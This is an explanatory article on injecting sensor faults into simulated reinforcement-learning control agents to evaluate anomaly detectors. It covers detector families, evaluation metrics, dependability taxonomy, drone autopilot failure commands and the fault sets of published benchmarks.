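# Injecting sensor faults into classic control and MuJoCo agents

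## Agents, sensors and detectors in simulated control tasks

Sensor fault injection tests software that monitors a machine. An experimenter runs a trained control agent in a physics simulator, lets it work normally for a while, and then corrupts the readings it receives from its simulated sensors, for instance by adding noise, setting a reading to zero, freezing it or delaying it. A separate program, the detector, receives the same readings and should raise an alarm. The experimenter, unlike the detector, knows the time step at which the fault began (the onset), and can therefore measure how reliably and quickly the detector responds.

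The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward. The tasks are small simulations such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft or making a jointed body walk.

### The control loop

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent reads an observation $o_t$, which is a vector of numbers. Each coordinate of that vector is a channel, and one can treat each channel as one sensor. The policy $\pi$, the function that training produced, turns the observation into an action $a_t$. The simulator applies the action to the true physical state $s_t$, computes the next state with its physics $f$, and returns the next observation:

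$$a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = s_{t+1}.$$

The last equality holds only while the sensors work. Papers in this field mostly use $s_t$ for both the sensor reading and the true state, which causes confusion only in episodes with a sensor fault. An episode is one run of the loop, from a starting state to a success, a failure or a step limit.

Every action changes what the agent reads next. One wrong reading can therefore cause a wrong action, which moves the machine to a different state and changes the readings that follow.

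### The tasks and their channels

| Task | Physics | Channels | Actions | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | classic control | 4 | 2 pushes | 500 |
| Acrobot | classic control | 6 | 3 torques | 500 |
| LunarLander | Box2D | 8 | 4 engine commands | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | MuJoCo | 17 | 6 joint torques | 1000 |
| Ant | MuJoCo | 27 (105 by default) | 8 joint torques | 1000 |
| Humanoid | MuJoCo | 45 (348 by default) | 17 joint torques | 1000 |

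In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The *Cart Pole* page in the Farama Foundation's manual for Gymnasium, the free library that supplies most of these tasks, lists four channels: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The episode ends early if the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart runs off the track.

Acrobot is a chain of two links hanging from a fixed point, with a motor at the joint between them, and the agent has to swing the free end above a line. The Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* page lists six channels, which give the cosine and sine of each joint angle instead of the angles themselves, followed by the two angular velocities. The cosine and sine of each angle must satisfy $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, so a fault on only one of them usually yields a combination that no position of the arm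 could produce.

LunarLander has eight channels: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, angular velocity, and two flags that are 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Noise on a flag produces values such as 0.3, which never occur in a clean episode, but a flag stuck at 0 looks normal until the craft lands. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the channels do not share consistent units (angular velocity is in units of 0.4 radians per second), so an error of the same size represents a different physical change on each. The task runs on Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine, and Gymnasium lists it under Box2D. Researchers often group it with classic control, as Danesh and Fern (2021) do in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*.

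The larger bodies run on MuJoCo, an engine that simulates jointed bodies in contact with the ground. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page lists 17 channels, made up of eight positions and nine velocities, and leaves out the runner's forward position by default. One step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the episode never ends early, even if the runner falls. Ant has four legs, and the Farama Foundation lists 13 positions, 14 velocities and 78 contact-force values for it. Humanoid is a walking figure, and by default its episode ends when its torso height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives a step of 0.015 seconds and 348 channels, of which only 22 are positions and 23 are velocities. The other 303 hold inertias, forces and body velocities that the simulator computes, and a real robot would have no sensor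 for many of them. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the most extensive detector study on these tasks, uses 27 channels for Ant and 45 for Humanoid, which match the position and velocity counts alone.

Results under the same task name in two papers may come from different bodies with different sensors. Danesh and Fern run Ant, HalfCheetah and two other walkers in Bullet, a rival to MuJoCo that most people use through its Python interface, PyBullet, and their Ant has 28 channels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) reports five state dimensions for its CartPole and 23 for its HalfCheetah.

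Researchers train the policies with standard algorithms. For tasks with a short list of actions, they mostly use a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the highest. For tasks controlled by joint torques, they use TD3, whose policy outputs the torques directly. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps. It averages a reward of about 230, where 200 counts as solving the task. The experimenters then freeze the policy so that it cannot learn to compensate for the fault.

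### Sensor faults, actuator faults and changed physics

If the lander hovers at height 1.0 but its height channel reads 0.5, it has a sensor fault, which breaks $o_t = s_t$ while the engines and gravity work as before. If the main engine keeps firing after the policy has commanded it to stop, the readings are correct but the actuator is faulty, so $f$ receives an action other than $a_t$. If gravity becomes stronger, the sensors and engines still work, but the change in physics replaces $f$ and the craft falls faster than it did in training.

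Researchers disagree about how to classify actuator faults. Haider and colleagues separate faults by whether they change the transition function. They argue that sensor noise hides part of the state but leaves the dynamics unchanged, whereas altering an action before it takes effect changes how the system responds to the policy. They therefore group altered actions with altered masses and outside forces. Danesh and Fern take a similar approach when they simulate wind by altering the agent's actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* puts actuator faults in their own category, which is useful here because the "stuck" fault in both papers by Mittag and colleagues is an actuator that keeps repeating an old command, not a sensor that keeps reporting an old value.

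The detector receives only sensor readings and commanded actions. In the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues deliberately exclude the executed actions from its input because ordinary logs would not contain them. An alarm means that readings and commands no longer fit together as they did in clean episodes, but it does not identify the cause. For example, a jump in height that the engines could not have produced might come from a faulty altimeter or a gust of wind.

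### Why handing over control needs a detector

A policy returns an action for any input vector of the right length, even when the readings are implausible, and Haider and colleagues point out that it does so without any sign of uncertainty. Average reward can fall sharply even when most sensors still work. Danesh and Fern corrupted at most a fifth of the channels at a time, and clamping a sensor to zero cut the LunarLander policy's average reward from 213.5 to 124.4. If an agent should hand control to a person or to a simpler, safer controller when its sensors fail, it therefore needs something outside the policy to trigger the handover.

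Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the detector does not supply a fallback. A sensor fault also limits the choice of fallback, because a backup controller that reads the broken sensor receives the same wrong values.

### Three families of detector

Researchers call conditions unlike those of training "out-of-distribution". Detectors for these conditions are fitted only on clean episodes. At each step, a detector outputs an anomaly score $z_t$, and higher values are stronger evidence that something has changed. Families of detectors differ in how much of the recent past they use to compute the score.

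**Marginal detectors** score each observation by itself. The standard example is the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the average that takes account of how the channels normally vary together. With $\mu$ the mean of the clean observations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix,

$$z_t = (o_t - \mu)^{\mathsf T} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (o_t - \mu),$$

where $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. Take two channels with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and ignore the correction. The reading (1, 1) scores about 1.05, and the reading (1, −1) scores 20. Each number is unremarkable alone, but the channels normally rise and fall together, and the second reading breaks that pattern.

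The method assumes that clean data roughly fill an ellipsoid. This assumption fails in Acrobot, where the sine and cosine of each joint angle form a point on a circle. The average of these points lies inside the circle, so a reading of (0, 0), which no joint angle can produce, may score as more normal than a real one. A marginal detector also cannot tell that a plausible reading is out of date.

**Window detectors** score a summary of the last $L$ observations. From the window $W_t = \{o_{t-L+1}, \dots, o_t\}$ one computes a feature vector $\phi(W_t)$, and then measures how far that vector lies from its clean values, for example with the same distance:

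$$z_t = (\phi(W_t) - \mu_\phi)^{\mathsf T} (\Sigma_\phi + \lambda I)^{-1} (\phi(W_t) - \mu_\phi).$$

In the six-task study, the features are each channel's mean, its spread and the differences between successive readings. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues also suggest slopes, autocorrelations and frequency content. A channel that stops moving has zero spread, so these features can reveal the fault even when each reading is ordinary on its own. Detection lags somewhat because most of the window still consists of clean readings just after the fault begins.

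**Transition detectors** learn to predict the next observation and score the error. In the simplest version a single network $\hat f$, trained on clean episodes, takes the current observation and action:

$$z_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat f(o_t, a_t) \rVert^2.$$

Some versions leave out the action; Danesh and Fern, for instance, predict from past observations alone. Including the action lets the detector distinguish a sudden drop that the policy commanded from one that it did not. A corrupted reading enters the calculation twice, first as the outcome to be predicted and one step later as an input to the next prediction.

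The best-known member of this family is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced. It replaces the single network with five, each trained on a different resample of the data, and each outputs a mean and a variance for every channel of the next observation instead of one guess. The detector draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, 1,000 in all, and scores the closest:

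$$z_t = \min_{b,k}\ \frac{1}{n} \bigl\lVert o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1}^{(b,k)} \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $b$ runs over the networks, $k$ over the samples and $n$ is the number of channels. Taking the minimum means that one good prediction is enough to call a step normal. In tests against the mean, median and maximum, Haider and colleagues found that the minimum worked best. They concede that with enough samples some guess would land near any outcome, faulty ones included, though they did not observe this at 200 per network.

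An alternative is to score how much the networks' predictions differ from one another. On CartPole, this score had an AUROC (defined below) of 0.49, no better than chance, compared with 0.96 for the prediction error. Haider and colleagues suggest this is because the networks tend to make the same mistake with the same confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

### From scores to alarms

A detector raises an alarm whenever its score $z_t$ is at or above a threshold $h$. Because the fault is not known in advance, the threshold must come from clean data. The six-task study sets it at the 95th percentile of clean scores for nearly all detectors, so about one clean step in twenty triggers a false alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses a stricter threshold for PEDM, the highest score on held-out clean data.

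Haider and colleagues tried the highest and the mean clean score as alarm thresholds and graded the alarms by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty steps caught. On CartPole, the highest score did better, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.62 for the mean. On HalfCheetah, the mean did better, with 0.83 against 0.60, because longer episodes produced more clean data with more stray peaks, which pushed the maximum too high.

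For this reason most comparisons between detectors use a measure that needs no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three faulty steps score 3, 5 and 8, and three clean steps score 1, 2 and 4. The faulty step scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except (3, 4), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the matched-time version, the clean steps come from the same time steps of a fault-free run with the same random seed.

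The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of clean steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to flag 95% of faulty steps. In the small example, catching all three faulty steps requires a threshold of 3, which also flags one clean step in three. This rate can be poor even when the AUROC is high. The top-ranked detector in the six-task study averages an AUROC of 0.958 but a false-positive rate at 95% detection of 0.128, or about one clean step in eight.

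Time to alarm is the number of steps from onset to the first score that reaches the threshold. Papers usually call it detection delay, which is easily confused with delayed readings, a kind of fault. If the scores from the onset are 3, 5 and 8 and the threshold is 4.5, the time to alarm is one step. When a detector never fires, *OOD-RL-Bench* records the last step of the episode, so an average can mix slow detections with misses. Short times can also mislead, because if one clean step in twenty exceeds the threshold and false alarms are independent of one another, a detector with no information about the fault would still raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average.

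## How engineers inject faults and classify sensor failures

Engineers injected faults into computers long before researchers injected them into reinforcement-learning agents. They wanted to test the fault-tolerance mechanisms that keep a railway signalling computer or a flight controller working when one of its parts breaks. Parts may take years to break on their own, so the engineers broke them on purpose. They also distinguish between fault, error and failure, which mean much the same in everyday speech.

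### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) arranges faults, errors and failures in a causal chain. A fault is the cause, such as a cracked solder joint. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and then it is active.

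The chain repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. If water gets into the lander's altimeter, the water is a fault inside the sensor, and the sensor fails when its height reading comes out wrong. For the policy, that failure is an external fault, which puts a wrong number into the observation. If the wrong number changes an engine command and the craft crashes, the whole control loop has failed. In these terms, the "sensor faults" in the agent literature are sensor failures, because experimenters alter the reading without modeling the physical cause.

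Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. A CartPole policy has only two actions, so a slightly wrong pole angle often leads to the same push as the correct angle.

Dormancy also affects how to measure time to alarm. If the lander's leg-contact flag is stuck at 0, the fault is dormant until touchdown, so counting from the injection includes the whole descent in the detector's time to alarm.

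### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed testing fault tolerance by injecting physical faults into a prototype of the system. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such an experiment by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

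| Set | Contents | For an agent with a faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, faults | what the experimenter injects | channel, fault type, size and onset |
| $A$, activations | the work the system does meanwhile | the policy, the task and the starting states |
| $R$, readouts | what the experimenter records | observations, anomaly scores, rewards |
| $M$, measures | what the experimenter computes from the rest | AUROC, time to alarm |

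The description should include the activations because the same fault can be harmless under one workload and disastrous under another. To keep the measures unbiased, the 1993 paper recommends drawing both $F$ and $A$ at random from the faults and workloads that the system is expected to meet in service. Experimenters cannot follow this advice literally for agent benchmarks such as LunarLander, because there are no repair records to show how often each sensor fails, so they have to choose the mix of faults themselves.

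The paper's test case was Delta-4, a European project to build a fault-tolerant computer network. Four computers each connected to a local network through a controller that was supposed to disconnect itself when its hardware failed. The engineers forced up to three chip pins at a time to a logical 0 or 1, choosing among 86 chips on one controller board. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly 69 days of machine time.

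A current sensor at each injection point showed whether the fault had produced an error, which it had in 93% of experiments. The engineers excluded the other 7% when they estimated how well the mechanisms coped with errors. Some errors seemed to disappear without triggering a hardware alarm. The engineers could not always tell whether another mechanism had removed such an error or it remained in the system and could still cause a failure.

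### Fault coverage

The standard measure of a fault-tolerance mechanism is its coverage, the conditional probability that the mechanism works given that a fault has occurred:

$$c = P(\text{mechanism works} \mid \text{fault occurred}).$$

For a detector, "works" could mean that it raises an alarm within 50 steps. Coverage is conditional on a fault occurring, so it doesn't measure how often faults happen, and an engineer has to get the fault rate from elsewhere. If faults arrive at rate $\lambda$ and coverage is $c$, uncovered faults arrive at rate $\lambda(1-c)$. With one fault per 1,000 hours and a coverage of 0.99, an uncovered fault occurs about once in 100,000 hours.

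In Delta-4, the first version of the system had a coverage of 85.02%. Software corrections raised it to 90.32%, and a controller with duplicated hardware reached 99.55%. The last figure comes from 4,019 experiments in which the fault produced an error, of which the system failed to tolerate 18:

$$\hat c = 1 - \frac{18}{4019} = 0.9955.$$

Another 4,019 experiments would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, expresses that uncertainty and behaves well when the proportion is close to 1:

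$$\frac{\hat c + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 4019$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from 99.29% to 99.72%. Arlat and colleagues report slightly narrower limits, 99.34% and 99.70%, which the same formula gives with $z = 1.645$. Each of these is a one-sided 95% confidence limit, so together they enclose the true coverage with about 90% confidence.

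A range of less than half a percentage point matters here because reliability depends on the uncovered share, which roughly doubles from one end of the range to the other. Under the more optimistic of two models, the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single computer before its first failure. Given the confidence limits on coverage, that factor could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000.

The interval is also valid only if the injected faults resemble those in service. Suppose a detector catches 99% of noise faults and 60% of frozen sensors. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its coverage is 79.5%. If nine in ten real faults are frozen sensors, coverage in service falls to 63.9%, and running more episodes with the original mix would not reveal the difference.

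Coverage can also depend on time. If $T$ is the time from fault to alarm, then $C(t) = P(T \le t)$ is the share of faults caught within $t$ steps. This curve usually levels off below 1 because the detector misses some faults altogether, so the average time to alarm depends on how misses are counted. Suppose the alarm comes after five steps on average in eight of ten episodes, and the other two end 200 steps after onset with no alarm. Averaging over only the eight alarms gives 5 steps. Arlat and colleagues used this method and conceded that it is optimistic. Counting each miss as 200 steps, as *OOD-RL-Bench* does, gives 44. A reader needs the share of missed faults to interpret either average.

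### Tools for injecting faults

*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys the equipment. A typical set-up has an injector that draws on a library of faults, a generator that gives the target system work to do, and a monitor that records what happens. The main choice is whether to inject faults in hardware or in software.

Some hardware tools, such as Messaline, which the Delta-4 engineers used, inject faults through the pins of a chip. Others bombard the chip with heavy ions or put it in an electromagnetic field. These last two methods imitate natural disturbances, but the experimenter cannot control exactly when or where the fault occurs. Software tools overwrite memory or registers while a program runs. A timer or an event, such as the program reaching a particular instruction, can trigger the injection. Software tools are cheaper than hardware tools, but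 they cannot reach parts of the machine that software cannot access, and their extra code may disturb the program under test.

The results of a fault-injection test depend on the injection method. Researchers in Vienna applied heavy ions, pin-level injection and electromagnetic interference to the same fault-tolerant computer, MARS, and the three methods produced different types of error. Pin-level faults mainly tested detection mechanisms outside the processor, while the other two methods were better at testing those in software. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues later compared the three physical methods with a software method on the same machine in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (2003). With Xception, a software tool from the University of Coimbra, up to 73% of the faults injected into certain parts of a processor led to wrong results that no mechanism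 detected.

Corrupting an agent's observations is a form of software fault injection in a simulated system. The experimenter can choose the exact step and channel to corrupt, repeat the episode with the same random seed, and leave everything else unchanged. Every simulated fault follows a predefined rule, so the results depend on how well that rule describes a broken sensor.

### The standard sensor faults

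Lists of sensor faults come mostly from people who operate real sensors. For example, *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) catalogues the common faults seen in deployed sensor networks and relates them to features useful for modelling the data. The table gives eight fault types that recur in engineering. In the table, $x_t$ is the true value, $y_t$ is the reading and $t_0$ is the time the fault begins. In the examples, a pole tilts through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, and the fault begins at the third reading.

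| Fault | Reading from onset | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y_t = x_t + b$ | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 (with $b = 2$) |
| Wrong gain | $y_t = k\,x_t$ | 1, 2, 4.5, 6, 7.5 (with $k = 1.5$) |
| Drift | $y_t = x_t + r\,(t - t_0)$ | 1, 2, 3, 4.5, 6 (with $r = 0.5$) |
| Noise | $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t$ random | 1, 2, 3.4, 3.7, 5.2 |
| Spike | $y_t = x_t + a$ at $t_0$ only | 1, 2, 23, 4, 5 (with $a = 20$) |
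| Stuck value | $y_t = c$ | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 (with $c$ the last good reading) |
| Loss of signal | no reading | 1, 2, –, –, – |
| Delay | $y_t = x_{t-d}$ | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 (with $d = 2$) |

Some of these faults are hard to detect. A bias makes the reading jump once, after which every step-to-step change is correct. Drift causes no jump. A gain error shrinks to zero as the true value approaches zero. A good CartPole policy keeps the pole angle near zero, so successful control helps hide the fault. Under a delay, every reading is a real measurement from an earlier step.

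Avižienis and colleagues sort failures by whether the content or the timing of the service is wrong. Bias, gain, drift, noise and spikes are content failures, and delay is a timing failure. They call a stuck value a halt, because the output becomes constant, and loss of signal is silence, a special case of a halt. Engineers often design components to fall silent when they break, because a missing message is easier to recognise than a plausible wrong one. But a simulated agent's observation is a vector of fixed length, so the experimenter has to replace the missing reading with some number, usually zero, which turns the silence into a content failure.

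### Permanent, transient and intermittent faults

The formulas do not state how long a fault lasts. One can add that with a switch $m_t$, which is 1 while the fault is present and 0 otherwise. If $g_t$ is the faulty reading from the table, then

$$y_t = (1 - m_t)\,x_t + m_t\,g_t.$$

For a permanent fault, such as a severed cable, the switch stays at 1 from the onset. For a transient fault, such as a burst of radio interference, it returns to 0 after a while. An intermittent fault switches on and off repeatedly, as when a loose connector loses contact with each vibration. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to cover both transient physical faults and software bugs that nobody can reliably reproduce.

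After an alarm, a permanent fault calls for cutting off the sensor, whereas a system can often handle a transient one by repeating the measurement. Detectors that average over a window may miss a fault that lasts only two or three steps. In a control loop, the effects can outlast the fault, because a few wrong actions may leave the machine in an unusual position after the readings are correct again. An alarm at that stage counts as correct if the experimenter labels the disturbed behaviour, but as false if the experimenter labels only the faulty readings.

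### Residuals and redundant sensors

Before anyone trained a neural network to detect sensor faults, engineers detected them by comparing each reading with a value that should agree with it. The difference, called a residual, stays near zero while everything works, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold.

The simplest comparison is between two sensors that measure the same quantity. If one altimeter reads 1.0 and another reads 0.5, at least one is wrong, but the residual of 0.5 does not show which. If a third altimeter reads 1.0 and only one of the three has failed, the faulty one is the altimeter that reads 0.5. Locating a fault, which engineers call isolating it, therefore requires more information than detecting it.

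A system can also use voting, in which it reads three altimeters and takes the middle reading. Voting hides the first failure, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking can conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. When a second altimeter fails, the majority may be wrong. Practical systems therefore report disagreements even when voting has masked the fault. Voting also fails if one cause, such as ice, affects all three sensors alike.

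The agents in these benchmarks have one sensor per quantity, so they cannot vote. They do have analytical redundancy, which means that physical laws link the readings of different sensors. In CartPole, the cart's position $p$ advances at each step by its velocity $v$ times the step length $\tau$, so the residual

$$r_t = p_{t+1} - p_t - \tau v_t$$

is zero apart from rounding. A stuck position sensor gives $r_t = -\tau v_t$, which reveals the fault whenever the cart moves. A constant bias $b$ on the position gives a residual of $b$ for one step and zero thereafter, because the bias cancels in the subtraction. If all channels are late by the same number of steps, the residual is again zero after the onset, since old positions and old velocities agree with one another. Exposing that fault takes a comparison with the agent's actions.

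To locate a fault, engineers build several residuals that depend on different sensors and look at which ones react. CartPole allows a second residual that compares the pole's angle with its angular velocity. A third compares the change in the cart's velocity with the acceleration that physics predicts from the action, the angle and the angular velocity. For a noise fault, which does not cancel, the pattern is:

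| Noisy sensor | Position residual | Angle residual | Acceleration residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | reacts | zero | zero |
| Cart velocity | reacts | zero | reacts |
| Pole angle | zero | reacts | reacts |
| Pole angular velocity | zero | reacts | reacts |

The first two sensors each have a unique pattern, but the last two share one. A fourth residual, for the pole's angular acceleration, would not separate them because it depends on both sensors. The engineer would have to compare the residuals' sizes or timing.

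A transition detector uses the same method with a trained network in place of the physical law, and its prediction error on each channel is a residual. Summing the squared errors into one score discards the pattern that would help locate the fault. Keeping the errors separate helps only partly, because a faulty reading used as input to the next prediction can distort the predictions for healthy channels. Choosing a backup controller that avoids the broken sensor requires knowing which sensor failed.

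### Failure commands in drone autopilots

Present-day drone software, such as the open-source autopilot PX4, has fault injection built in. PX4's *System Failure Injection* describes a console command that makes a chosen part fail during a flight. The command works in simulation and, with suitable firmware, on a real drone, where the pilot can also trigger a failure from a switch on the remote control. The purpose is to test the autopilot's failsafe behaviour, so the result of interest is how the drone responds to the failure.

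Typing `failure gyro stuck -i 1` freezes the first gyroscope, which tests whether the autopilot can use the remaining sensors. Without the instance number, the command freezes every gyroscope on board, which tests the loss of all redundancy. Typing `failure gyro ok` restores normal readings.

Gyroscopes and accelerometers support the most failure types. `off` stops the readings, and `stuck` repeats one value. `wrong` adds a constant bias, `garbage` adds uniform random noise within set limits, and `drift` adds a bias that grows every second. The command's syntax also includes `slow`, `delayed` and `intermittent`, but these have no effect on any component. The agent benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues do inject delayed readings, but not frozen sensors.

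The same fault name can mean different things on different components. On a GPS receiver, `wrong` changes the reported signal quality but not the position, so it does not test whether the autopilot can cope with a false position. In one of the simulators, `stuck` on the camera-based position system repeats the last good measurement with new timestamps, so a program that checks only message age would accept it.

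PX4 can simulate a motor failure with or without reporting it to the autopilot. With `off`, the software marks the motor as failed and redistributes its work among the others. With `wrong`, the motor stops, but the autopilot keeps calculating as if it were running. Comparing flights under the two settings would show how much a failure detector could contribute, because the tester changes only whether the failure is reported to the control software.

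A tester also has to confirm that the fault took effect. On real hardware, PX4 accepts a command to break the airspeed sensor, but no component carries it out. The drone flies normally, and a tester who doesn't check would record that it had survived the fault. The Delta-4 engineers fitted current sensors to their injection points to avoid this mistake. An earlier edition of PX4's *System Failure Injection* did not include the `drift` failure type and included a warning that many failure types were not broadly implemented.

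ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, sets its simulated faults through numerical parameters. ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* gives the example of setting `SIM_ACC_RND` to 3, which adds noise of 3 metres per second squared to the accelerometer. Because the noise is set in physical units, an engineer can compare it directly with the vibration measured on a real aircraft.

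## Which faults the reinforcement-learning benchmarks inject

Five published benchmarks inject faults into simulated tasks to test detectors on trained agents. The one by Danesh and Fern focuses most on sensors, with four sensor faults and four faults that change the physics or the effect of the agent's actions.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed only the physics in tasks whose observations are short vectors. In CartPole, for instance, they set gravity, the masses, the pole's length and the pushing force to between 0.1 and 10 times their default values. They corrupted observations only in Pong, where the observations are images, by adding noise, blurring the images or lowering their resolution.

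Haider and colleagues altered masses, outside forces and the agent's actions. They left sensor faults out of their scenarios because they consider these faults well understood, and they argue that classical methods for detecting sensor noise apply directly to most agents.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that adds correlated noise, either to the observation or to the state and action before the simulator computes the next step. Its argument, as summarised in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), is that earlier benchmarks drew fresh noise at every step, whereas many real disturbances persist from one reading to the next.

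*OOD-RL-Bench*, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, injects nine faults. Their six-task study of November 2026 starts from the same nine and keeps the four that qualified in every environment.

The table sorts these faults by engineering type. A dash means that the benchmark has no such fault.

| Fault | Danesh and Fern | Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Haider and colleagues | Nasvytis and colleagues | Mittag and colleagues |
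|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | only mixed with noise, on two tasks | – | – | – | only as part of "regime switch" |
| Wrong gain | yes | – | – | – | perhaps as part of "regime switch" |
| Drift | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Noise | yes | images only | – | yes, correlated over time | yes |
| Spike | – | images only | – | – | – |
| Stuck at the last reading | – | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of signal, replaced by 0 | yes, permanent | – | – | – | yes, at random steps |
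| Delay | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Actuator fault | altered actions, as "wind" | – | yes | noise on the action | yes |
| Changed physics | yes | yes | yes | noise on the state | yes |

None of the five benchmarks freezes a sensor at its last reading or applies a constant bias by itself, although PX4 offers both. Only the 2026 benchmark includes delay.

### Danesh and Fern's sensor faults

Danesh and Fern trained one policy for each of seven tasks and recorded 10,000 clean episodes per task. They then recorded 1,000 faulty episodes for each combination of task and fault. In each faulty episode, the fault began at a random step and lasted to the end. The policy acted on the corrupted readings, so its behaviour changed too.

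The four sensor faults are:

- **Independent noise** adds a fresh random number from a normal distribution at every step.
- **Sensor shutdown** sets the reading to zero.
- **Calibration failure** multiplies the reading by a constant.
- **Sensor drift** adds an error that grows as the episode goes on.

Shutdown needs no constant. For the others, Danesh and Fern chose different values for each task:

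| Task | Channels | Noise (mean, standard deviation) | Calibration factor | Drift constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 2, 2 | 10 | 0.005 |
| CartPole | 4 | 1, 2 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0, 1 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Ant | 28 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |
| Hopper | 15 | 0, 1 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |
| Walker2D | 22 | 0, 0.12 | 1.25 | 0.00002 |

The benchmarks use constants chosen so that the policy does not fall or crash soon after the fault begins, because a crash is trivial to detect and the purpose is to raise the alarm before one happens. For the same reason, they corrupt at most a fifth of the channels, with a random subset picked for each episode. This limit allows one channel in Acrobot and LunarLander and up to five in Ant. In CartPole, a fifth of the channels is less than one, so corrupting even a single sensor exceeds the limit.

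The size of a fault reflects how much a particular policy can tolerate, and some of the resulting readings are physically impossible. In Acrobot, four of the six channels are sines and cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. If the true value is 0, noise with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 pushes about three readings in four outside that range. A simple range check would catch this fault within a few steps. Because the noise has a non-zero mean, the fault also combines bias with noise.

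The definition of drift is less clear. Engineers use the term for a steadily growing offset. Danesh and Fern instead describe injected noise whose magnitude increases with the time step, and *Anomalous RL Environments*, the page that accompanies their code, gives the same description. If the error grows by the listed constant at each step, it reaches only 0.02 in HalfCheetah after 1,000 steps, a sixth of the standard deviation of the noise fault on the same task.

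### Predicting several steps ahead

Danesh and Fern's main detector is a transition detector called a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). It is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from step to step, so its predictions can draw on the whole episode so far. It predicts a range of possible next readings by learning the quantiles of the next reading, the values below which a given share of outcomes falls. Computing randomly chosen quantiles produces random samples of the next reading.

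There is a separate network for each channel. To predict $\Delta$ steps ahead, the detector feeds each sampled reading back into the network as if the sensor had reported it, and repeats this until it reaches the target step. Five independently trained models each produce eight samples, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} \bigl\lVert o_t - \hat o_t^{(i)} \bigr\rVert_1,$$

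where the norm adds up the absolute errors over all channels. PEDM differs in using the action, predicting only one step ahead and scoring the closest sample instead of the average.

The prediction horizon $\Delta$ matters most for drift. Suppose a sensor's offset grows by $r$ per step. A one-step prediction starts from a reading that already contains nearly all of the offset, so if the network carries that offset forward, the error is only the latest increment, $r$. A prediction made $\Delta$ steps earlier does not include the drift since then, so its error is about $r\Delta$. In LunarLander, the error rises from 0.0001 at $\Delta = 1$ to 0.002 at $\Delta = 20$.

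Danesh and Fern tested horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps, and the results fit this account. At one step, drift was much harder to detect than the other sensor faults, and longer horizons helped significantly. Longer horizons made shutdown harder to detect, because shutdown takes effect at once and a longer horizon spreads its effect on the score over many steps. A longer horizon also delays the alarm, since the detector has to wait for the reading it predicted.

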